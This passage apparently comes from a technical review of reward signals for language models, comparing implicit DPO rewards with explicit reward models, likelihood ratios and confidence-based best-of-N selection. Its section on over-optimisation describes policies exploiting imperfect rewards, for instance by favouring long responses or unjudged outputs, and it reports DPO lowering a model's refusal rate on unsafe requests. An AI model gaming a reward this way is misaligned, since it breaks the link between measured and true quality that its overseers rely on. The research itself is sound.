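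The discriative method was an encoder, a network that reads the whole text and outputs a class. The main generative method was an autoregressive model that sees the label first and then predicts the text. To classify a document, it computes the document's likelihood after each possible label and picks the label that gives the highest likelihood. Another generative method, text diffusion, learns to restore corrupted text. The comparison also included masked language modelling, which learns to fill in hidden words, one of which can be the label. The paper calls this method "pseudo-generative" because it never models the full probability of the text given the label.

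| Model size | Best with little data | Best with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | None (all near chance) | Encoder |
| 6 layers | Text diffusion | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion | Masked language model |

The 6-layer results fit the classical picture fairly well. With one layer, the generative models had no advantage on small training sets, perhaps because modelling a whole text is too hard for such a small network. With twelve layers they had that advantage, but the encoder no longer did best on large training sets.

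A classifier can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated, and the calibration results were less favourable to the generative approach. In a dataset of film-review sentences with five grades, from very negative to very positive, Kasa and colleagues found that the encoder was well calibrated with any amount of data, while the masked model needed a lot of data to match it. Across the datasets, larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones and were sometimes worse.

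The order of text and label also mattered. With the label after the text, the autoregressive model predicted it like any other next token, which is closer to how people normally use a language model as a classifier. The model usually did worse in this order with little data and better with all of it. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) also calls a formulation now common with pre-trained language models "pseudo-generative", to distinguish it from true models of text and label together.

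All of these models were small, with at most about 160 million parameters, and none were pre-trained. Kasa and colleagues also drew their training and test data from the same source, so they did not test the models on unfamiliar text, which matters most for a reward.

### Why a generative classifier may avoid shortcuts

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides the best evidence on unfamiliar data. A shortcut is a feature that usually goes with the label but isn't what the label means. In one dataset of celebrity photos, the task is to identify blond hair. Very few of the photos show blond men, so a classifier can do well by treating "man" as evidence against blond hair. Its average accuracy looks fine, but it fails on blond men. This failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst.

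Their text dataset was CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. The first three rows below compare their main methods. The last two come from a control experiment that used the generative classifier's architecture.

| Training method on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, with balanced classes | 90.1% | 58.1% |
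| Generative: text given label | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Control: label given text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Control: text, then label given text | 91.7% | 35.4% |

The generative classifier scored 8 points higher than standard training on the worst group but almost 11 points lower on average. Balancing the classes achieved more than half of the worst-group gain with almost no loss in average accuracy. The image results favoured the generative approach more clearly. It had the best accuracy under changed conditions on all four datasets and the best average accuracy on three.

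Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Once a discriminative classifier has found a shortcut that labels most of the training examples correctly and confidently, its loss on those examples is close to zero, so training on them no longer pushes it to find the real feature. It tends to memorise the remaining exceptions instead. A generative classifier has to predict the whole text, including the shortcut and the real feature, and it can always improve its prediction of some word.

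They checked this by measuring the gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the model. In the discriminative model, the gradient from the majority of comments soon vanished, and the minority group's decayed later. In the generative model, both groups kept contributing about equally throughout training.

The control experiment rules out a simpler explanation, that predicting text teaches a network better features. In the last row of the table, the model learned to predict the comment and then the label, and its worst-group accuracy didn't improve. The benefit appeared only when the model predicted the text from the label. This suggests that a language model's training on text won't, by itself, protect its later judgements from shortcuts.

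Li and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with one real feature, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. The generative classifier made almost no use of the shortcut after 16 examples, whereas logistic regression relied on it until it was trained on thousands. But when the researchers made the real feature four times as noisy, logistic regression did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Generative classifiers rely most on whatever predicts the label most consistently. This helps if the real feature is the most consistent one, but it's not obvious that writing quality is that kind of feature.

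A classifier that resists shortcuts can also be sensitive to damaged text. Kasa and colleagues deleted random tokens from the test documents until each classifier's score had dropped by 10%. The 12-layer encoder reached that point after losing 51% of the tokens, and the autoregressive classifier after losing only 38%. Replacing tokens with random ones produced a smaller gap in the same direction.

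### Joint energy-based models

One could hope to combine the accuracy of a discriminative classifier with the advantages of a generative one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, tried this with images. An image classifier computes a logit $f(u)[c]$ for each class, and these logits have the same arbitrary offset as a language model's. A joint energy-based model uses the offset to store how probable the image itself is:

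$$p(u,c) = \frac{\exp f(u)[c]}{Z}, \qquad p(u) = \frac{\sum_{c} \exp f(u)[c]}{Z}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels $Z$ and gives back the ordinary classifier. Training maximises $\log p(c \mid u) + \log p(u)$. The first term is standard, but the second is difficult because $Z$ is unknown, so the training loop has to draw sample images from the model. It takes random noise or an earlier sample, nudges it 20 times towards higher $p(u)$ with a little randomness added, and then adjusts the network to give real images a higher $p(u)$ than the resulting sample.

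The hybrid was only slightly less accurate than a standard network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it scored 92.9% against the standard network's 95.8%. Most of this gap came from removing batch normalisation, a common training aid; the standard network scored 93.6% without it. On the harder CIFAR-100, the hybrid scored 72.2% against 74.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its probabilities there were almost perfectly calibrated, whereas the ordinary classifier was badly overconfident. The hybrid was also harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image.

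The results for $p(u)$ itself are less encouraging. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether models trained on CIFAR-10 give lower likelihoods to unfamiliar images, such as photos of house numbers. Glow, a conventional generative model, gave the unfamiliar image the higher likelihood in 95% of comparisons with a familiar one. The hybrid ranked 67% of pairs correctly, but ranking them by a standard classifier's confidence in its top class was correct for 93%. A high $p(u)$ didn't identify the best pictures either. Among the images that the hybrid generated, the hundred with the highest $p(u)$ were all cars, and within each class the top-scoring images were plain, with a centred object on a white background.

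The models also diverged regularly during training, and the researchers had to restart them with gentler settings. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) reports that the original method was still less accurate than an ordinary classifier, and suggests that this may be because its energy changes too sharply between nearby points. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions are more stable and need less compute, but they either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a second network trained as an adversary. Almost all the evaluations so far have used images, so there is little reason yet to expect the same gains for text.

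### How a ratio of likelihoods measures quality

To apply all this to rewards, let the response $y$ be the input to classify and "good" the class, for a fixed prompt $x$. "Good" could mean correct, or approved by a human judge. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, write Bayes' rule for this case as

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

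Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the base model, which imitates responses in general, and $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$ is a model of good responses only. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(y \mid x, \text{good}) - \log p(y \mid x) = \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y) - \log p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

The last term is the overall share of good responses to the prompt, which is the same for every response, so the likelihood ratio between the two models ranks responses by their chance of being good. Raw likelihood, even under the model of good responses, also depends on $\log p(y \mid x)$, which measures how common the response is.

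Suppose half of the base model's responses to some prompt are good. Response A is a stock answer with a base probability of 0.3 and a 0.4 chance of being good. Response B is unusual, with a base probability of 0.01, but has a 0.9 chance of being good.

| Response | Base probability | Chance of being good | Probability among good responses | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
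| B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.018 | +0.59 |

The base model makes A 30 times as likely as B. The model of good responses still makes A 13 times as likely, even though it is exactly right about how often each response occurs among the good ones. B would get the higher raw likelihood only if A's chance of being good were below 0.03. Training a policy only on approved answers therefore doesn't make its raw likelihood a measure of quality. Dividing each response's likelihood under the model of good responses by its likelihood under the base model ranks B first.

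The formula for the best policy under KL-penalised training has the same structure. If the reward is $\log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ and $\beta = 1$, that policy is exactly $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$. Pandey and colleagues show that the policy and this conditional distribution also agree for rewards that fit the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO reward can therefore be read as comparing how often a response occurs among good ones with how often it occurs at all.

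In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) show the effect of the subtraction on real text. They trained a small language model on film reviews, each preceded by a marker for positive or negative. When this model generated text, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. They used it only to compare how likely each possible next word was under the two markers, and steered a larger model, GPT-2 XL, towards words that were more likely under the positive one. A word like "cinematic" is likely under both markers, so its likelihoods cancel out in the comparison. Human raters found that the larger model could continue passages from books in a book-like style while keeping to the requested tone.

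This comparison sets good text against bad text instead of all text. The log-ratio then equals the log-odds that the response is good, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Odds rise with probability, so for a given prompt the log-ratio ranks responses in the same order as their probability of being good.

This assumes that both models are accurate, and the ratio is much more sensitive to errors than the example suggests. The log-ratios of A and B differ by only 0.81. If the two models' errors differ by an average of 0.01 per token in the same direction, the total over a 300-token response is 3, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Errors that both models share cancel, which is a reason to start both from the same network. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) warns that fitting the two models separately and dividing them rarely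 works well for text, because the errors accumulate. It recommends training a discriminative model instead, a classifier that tells the two kinds of text apart, and reading the ratio from its log-odds.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The robustness that Li and colleagues found in generative models does not support using a policy's raw likelihood as a reward. Although language models are generative, a policy models the answer given the question. If the task is to choose the correct answer, then the answer plays the role of the label and $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is a discriminative score. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues also describe current methods for reasoning and code completion as discriminative, because these methods sample an answer given the context. They suggest a generative version as future work, which would measure how probable the question is given each candidate answer.

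The likelihood ratio is closer to a generative classifier, since it treats the response as the text and "good" as the label. However, Ng and Jordan distinguish generative from discriminative classifiers by what training optimises, and the same family of models can be fitted either way. DPO has the form of a ratio between two generative models, but its loss is discriminative because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair, not on how accurately the policy models good responses.

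Generative classifiers tend to do worse than discriminative ones on large datasets, so Krause and colleagues added a discriminative term to the training loss of their review model. The model became better at telling positive reviews from negative ones but worse at predicting the text of both.

A reward model that classifies its training pairs better may have done so by learning a shortcut, a danger that Li and colleagues describe. Once DPO ranks a training pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has almost no further effect on the policy, even if the policy separated the two responses by a shortcut. The shortcut could be as simple as a few tokens that happen to be common in preferred responses.

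## Does a policy trained on preferences rank new responses as well as a separate reward model?

An implicit reward model and an explicit one can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute a response's score. A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and uses it to compute the next token's probabilities. An implicit reward model's score is a likelihood ratio computed from those probabilities. An explicit reward model instead computes its score directly from the hidden representation of the finished response, as a weighted sum of the numbers in it.

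### The gap on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared policies used as implicit reward models with separately trained, explicit ones. They trained both kinds on three preference datasets, using language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, neither kind was clearly better, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, but the differences were modest. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit models also did better when only the prompts changed (from Reddit posts to news articles) and when only the responses changed (to ones written by Llama 3).

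A few points of accuracy can still matter in training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model picks better and worse ones, and DPO trains on those pairs. After ordinary DPO, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

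### Raw likelihood misranks even the training pairs

Dropping the reference model makes the ranking much worse. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred response the higher raw likelihood. Most scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for example, scored 42% on one validation set, or 54% with likelihoods averaged over length. Perfect training would have brought its score close to 100% for most of the penalty strengths they considered.

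The obstacle is the reference model's own ranking. Suppose it gives the rejected response $y^-$ a log-probability higher than that of the preferred response $y^+$ by $c$. Chen and colleagues proved that the trained policy puts the two in the right order only once the DPO loss on that pair satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has to fall to 0.31 if $c = 10$ and to 0.007 if $c = 50$. A loss of 0.007 means treating the preference as 99.3% certain. A gap of 50 is not extreme for long responses, since it averages 0.17 per token over 300 tokens.

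In practice, DPO rarely corrects many of the reference model's ranking errors. Chen and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on dialogues with human preference labels. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had misranked. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already ranked correctly.

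The likelihood ratio can still rank these pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues chose raw likelihood because it determines what the policy writes. Their result is a strong reason to subtract the reference model's log-likelihood when using the policy's log-likelihood as a reward.

### Verifying without being able to generate

One explanation for the gap between implicit and explicit models is that an implicit model has two jobs. Raising a response's reward also raises its probability, so the model would seem to need to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder. Razin and colleagues proved that this reasoning fails. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if

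$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\cdot \exp(\delta/\beta)$$

for every prompt, where $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of correct responses. It is easy to construct such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of every correct response by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood ratio now separates correct from incorrect responses by exactly $\delta$. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, and $\delta = \beta$, the new policy does so about 2.7 times in a trillion. It is a perfect verifier and is useless as a generator.

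The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find one. Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every network. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit model did not generate a single valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

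### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues found a better explanation by following a single training step. To simplify the algebra, they held the hidden representations $h$ fixed and trained only the final layer. Suppose the step uses a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. How does it change the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$? For an explicit model, to a close approximation,

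$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers follow a similar pattern. So $\bar y$ gains reward if its representation is more like that of $y^+$ than that of $y^-$. The exact words of $\bar y$ matter only through its representation, which largely reflects meaning, so a paraphrase of a good response usually gains reward too.

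For an implicit model, the step compares every token position in $\bar y$ with every position in the two training responses:

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \big[S(y^+) - S(y^-)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{k,l}(v)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,v_{<l}} \big\rangle$$

The inner product now measures how similar the text before the two tokens is. The coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens themselves:

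$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{w} \pi(w \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(w \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If they are identical, $\rho$ is positive, and similarity to the preferred response raises the reward, as in an explicit reward model. If they differ, the two negative terms can outweigh the rest. These terms are largest when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

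In a made-up example of this effect, a prompt has four possible one-token answers, and training teaches the policy to prefer "Yes" to "No". All four answers follow the same prompt, so the inner product is the same for each and the last column gives the relative change in reward.

| Answer | Starting probability | $\rho$ with "Yes" | $\rho$ with "No" | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 |
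| Sure | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| No | 0.1 | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 |

Rewarding "Yes" lowers the rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" by the same amount, so the step doesn't teach the model which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed representations. On pairs of tokens that don't appear in the training data, an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the boundary between good and bad training responses also separates the new ones.

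Longer responses can make an implicit model rank worse than chance. Razin and colleagues wrote four sentences expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, then trained models to prefer agreement with statements from the Persona dataset. The implicit and explicit models both ranked the original sentences perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Eight stock sentences are an unusually narrow training set, so ordinary preference data should cause less extreme failures.

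### Results on chat, maths and code

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds on realistic data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, for one set of reward models and RewardMATH, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, for the other. A "token shift" keeps the subject but changes the wording. For UltraFeedback, they paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and for RewardMATH, they used another maths benchmark. A "domain shift" changes the subject, for instance from chat to maths and code.

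| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The contrast is sharpest in maths, where the implicit models fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance on a new benchmark. The 10-point deficit on familiar chat data is more surprising, because Lin and colleagues found none. Razin and colleagues suggest that new chat responses are a mild token shift, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. Training settings may also contribute, because Lin and colleagues gave the implicit models two passes through the data and the explicit models one, with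 different learning rates.

Implicit models were clearly better in one case, by 10 points, when reward models trained on chat were tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. When the models were trained on maths and tested on chat and code, both kinds scored close to chance. The advantage is of limited use for reinforcement learning, where a policy usually changes its wording but stays within a subject.

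Two other differences between the models don't explain the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations of unfinished responses, and it subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood. Explicit models trained on all intermediate representations did not show the same weakness, and implicit models still had it after the reference model was removed. Razin and colleagues also found that explicit models separate responses by wider margins relative to the spread of their scores, which gives reinforcement learning a clearer signal.

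Explicit reward models also outscored an implicit one on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while three explicit models of the same size from the Skywork series scored between 64.7 and 70.0. The Tulu and Skywork models were trained on different data, so the type of reward model may account for only part of the gap.

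### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can make the preferred responses less likely even as their margin over the rejected ones grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but in their simplest experiment the lost probability often went to the opposite answer. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

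This can happen because of how the network computes logits. Each token has its own vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden representation of the preceding text. Training on this pair moves the representation in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number for how affirmative the word is, with −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The difference is then +0.5, and moving the representation in that direction changes the logits in proportion to −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the logit for "Yes" increases the most. Another part of the update raises the logit for "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which part is stronger.

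This is a ranking error for the implicit reward. The likelihood ratio of "Yes" has risen and that of "No" has fallen, so the trained policy scores "Yes" above "No", the preferred response. A test of only the two training responses would miss the error, because "No" still scores higher than "Never".

The effect also appears in realistic safety training. When the researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In their theory, the drop comes from pairs whose two responses have hidden representations that are too similar. They score this similarity by summing the hidden representations over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than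 adding a term to the training loss for imitating the preferred responses.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Explicit reward models are also imperfect, and optimising too far against one can lower true quality, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call over-optimisation. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model.

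DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO and two related methods. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to explicit reward models also fits these win rates:

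$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the data.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared each policy's win rate with its accuracy as an implicit reward model. They found no discernible relationship among models of the same size, so a policy that writes better responses doesn't necessarily rank them better. Chen and colleagues had found that win rate and the accuracy of ranking by raw likelihood were connected, but only near the reference model. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising as win rates fell. A decline in the likelihood of preferred responses was also a poor warning sign, because win rates improved at first during the decline.

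Part of the problem is that preference data leave most responses unjudged. Suppose there are three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. One person prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when these two have equal probability, whatever that probability is, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The second policy almost always writes the response that nobody judged, and gives it the highest implicit reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would penalize this shift because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, but DPO trains only on the two judged responses and so doesn't penalize it.

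When the preference data don't determine how to rank responses, simple features such as length can influence the ranking. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted its likelihood ratio. Length predicted the ratio best for the smallest models and for policies tightly constrained to stay close to the reference model.

### Where implicit rewards have worked

Despite these problems, implicit rewards have improved policies. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from models already trained with DPO. The method sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the policy, used the policy's likelihood ratio to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds, length-adjusted win rates on a standard chat benchmark rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama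 3 model. Repeating DPO on the original preference dataset instead lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0% by the second round.

The bare likelihood ratio accounted for less than half of this gain. It favoured long responses, and the ones it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. With no length correction and no original data, one round brought Zephyr only to 13.3%. Subtracting a penalty for length raised that to 18.9%, and mixing in the original preference pairs raised it slightly more. The researchers saw no further improvement after three rounds.

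Chen and colleagues also report a case where an implicit reward beat an explicit one built from the same base model and data. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. This is encouraging, since a self-computed reward has to judge its own policy's output. But the pairs came from a dataset built by selecting the responses that the implicit reward scored highest and lowest among 16. Choosing pairs with the largest differences in its scores probably inflated its agreement rate.

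*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the policy's implicit reward to choose which human preference pairs to train on. The reward's accuracy matters less here than in labelling pairs, because people have already decided which response is better.

Reading the likelihood ratio one token at a time is also useful in long reasoning. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that training this ratio to predict whether whole solutions are correct also yields rewards for individual steps, without anyone labeling the steps. Adding step labels brought no further improvement in its experiments. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several later methods that also avoid step labels.

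*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a reinforcement learning method based on this idea. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same network. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs tests on the code. PRIME updates the reward model on these results, then trains the policy on both the results and the reward model's token rewards. PRIME reached the same training reward as training on the results alone in 40% of the steps. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on the results alone.

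PRIME's success depends on a steady supply of outside labels. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model in advance and then froze it, its accuracy on the policy's solutions started high but declined as the policy changed. Reward models that kept training on the program's labels became more accurate. Starting with a reward model already trained on 500,000 extra examples gave worse results than starting with a copy of the policy, perhaps because those examples came from other models and were less like what the policy wrote.

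## Are the outputs a model finds likely also the better ones?

PRIME and DPO get their information from outside the policy, from a program's checks or people's choices, but raw likelihood and confidence scores do not. The simplest way to test these scores is to leave the model unchanged, sample several answers to a question, and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of samples. It is an undemanding test because the score only has to rank answers the model writes anyway.

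### The likeliest of fifty answers

Huang and colleagues tried this with raw likelihood on GPT-3.5 and six small open models. The six tasks were school maths, competition maths, logic puzzles, and college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and kept the most likely one.

For every model on every task, the most likely of several sampled answers was right more often than a random sample. It often beat greedy decoding too, which is a tougher baseline because it takes the most probable token at each step and so already favours likely text. Every model beat its greedy baseline on at least one task, and there was no task where all the models failed to. Accuracy usually stopped rising after 10 or 20 samples.

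Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples increased, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, were too weak at a task for their likelihoods to be informative. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school maths, the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the working.

Huang and colleagues also compared the likelihoods of right and wrong answers on each task. Right answers to the MATH problems had visibly higher likelihoods than wrong ones, and the same was true for every combination of model and task they examined.

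### Selecting by confidence

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, selected answers by self-certainty instead. On a recent set of maths problems, it was the only one of their confidence measures that kept giving better results up to 64 samples, while the others levelled off or declined after 16. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three other benchmarks. Methods that use several samples use 64.

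| Method | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 82.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 84.0% | 48.0% | 39.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| Majority vote | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 91.0% | 64.1% | 50.9% |

Self-certainty clearly contains some information about correctness. But a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer and ignores the probabilities, did better on all three benchmarks. Giving confident answers more votes added at most 0.7 points. Self-certainty is most useful for tasks like writing code, where almost every response is different and a majority vote doesn't work. On code, it beat greedy decoding with both models that Kang and colleagues tried.

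Fu, Wang and colleagues (*Deep Think with Confidence*, 2025) got larger gains by measuring confidence over part of a solution. They scored each position by the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens in the average are then very unlikely. In one version, they averaged the score over the last 2,048 tokens of each solution, kept the most confident 10% of 512 solutions, and took a weighted vote among those.

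On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, this raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 97.0% with a plain majority vote to 99.9%. On the harder HMMT competition, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 69.6% to 83.9%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. That drop is about one problem, since HMMT has only 30, and Fu and colleagues blame it on overconfidence in wrong answers. Weighting the votes by confidence over whole solutions, without discarding any, never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

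These gains may need a lot of samples. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that with 128 solutions per question, the same kinds of measure barely changed the majority vote, except when the strictest filter left few votes.

*SCATR* (Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reports more negative results. Several confidence measures did little better than random selection at choosing among 16 answers, and the paper describes the problem as especially acute for code. It promotes its own alternative, a small network that reads the model's hidden representation of the finished answer. This network beat the best confidence measure by up to 9.1 points in maths and 6.1 in code, but it needs a few hundred problems with labelled answers. The result fits the advantage that explicit reward models have over implicit ones, since the hidden representation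 seems to contain information about correctness that the token probabilities lose.

A model's confidence in a solution may also depend little on whether the reasoning holds together. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, used likelihood, entropy or self-certainty to choose among ten solutions. They then disrupted the logic before computing the scores, either by shuffling the steps or by hiding all the earlier steps while scoring each one. If the scores depended on the logic, this should have made them much worse at choosing solutions. In most of their tests, accuracy changed only modestly, and sometimes it rose. Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mostly reflect how fluent each step is.

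### Easy questions look like good answers

The likelihood gap between right and wrong MATH answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mixes answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, with log-likelihoods around −5, and answers a hard question ten times and gets one right, with log-likelihoods around −50. Suppose also that likelihood is unrelated to correctness within each question. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong answer is to the hard one, so the right answer is always more likely. In one pair this is reversed, and the wrong answer is more likely. The other 18 pairs each contain two answers to the same question, and the right answer is more likely in half of them. Ranking by likelihood is therefore 90% accurate across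 all pairs but 50% accurate within either question, and GRPO only compares answers to the same question.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether likelier answers are more often correct, using Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across different questions, they usually were. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between likelihood and correctness was as often negative as positive and averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of competition math problems. Weighting each answer's vote by its probability often did worse than counting all votes equally.

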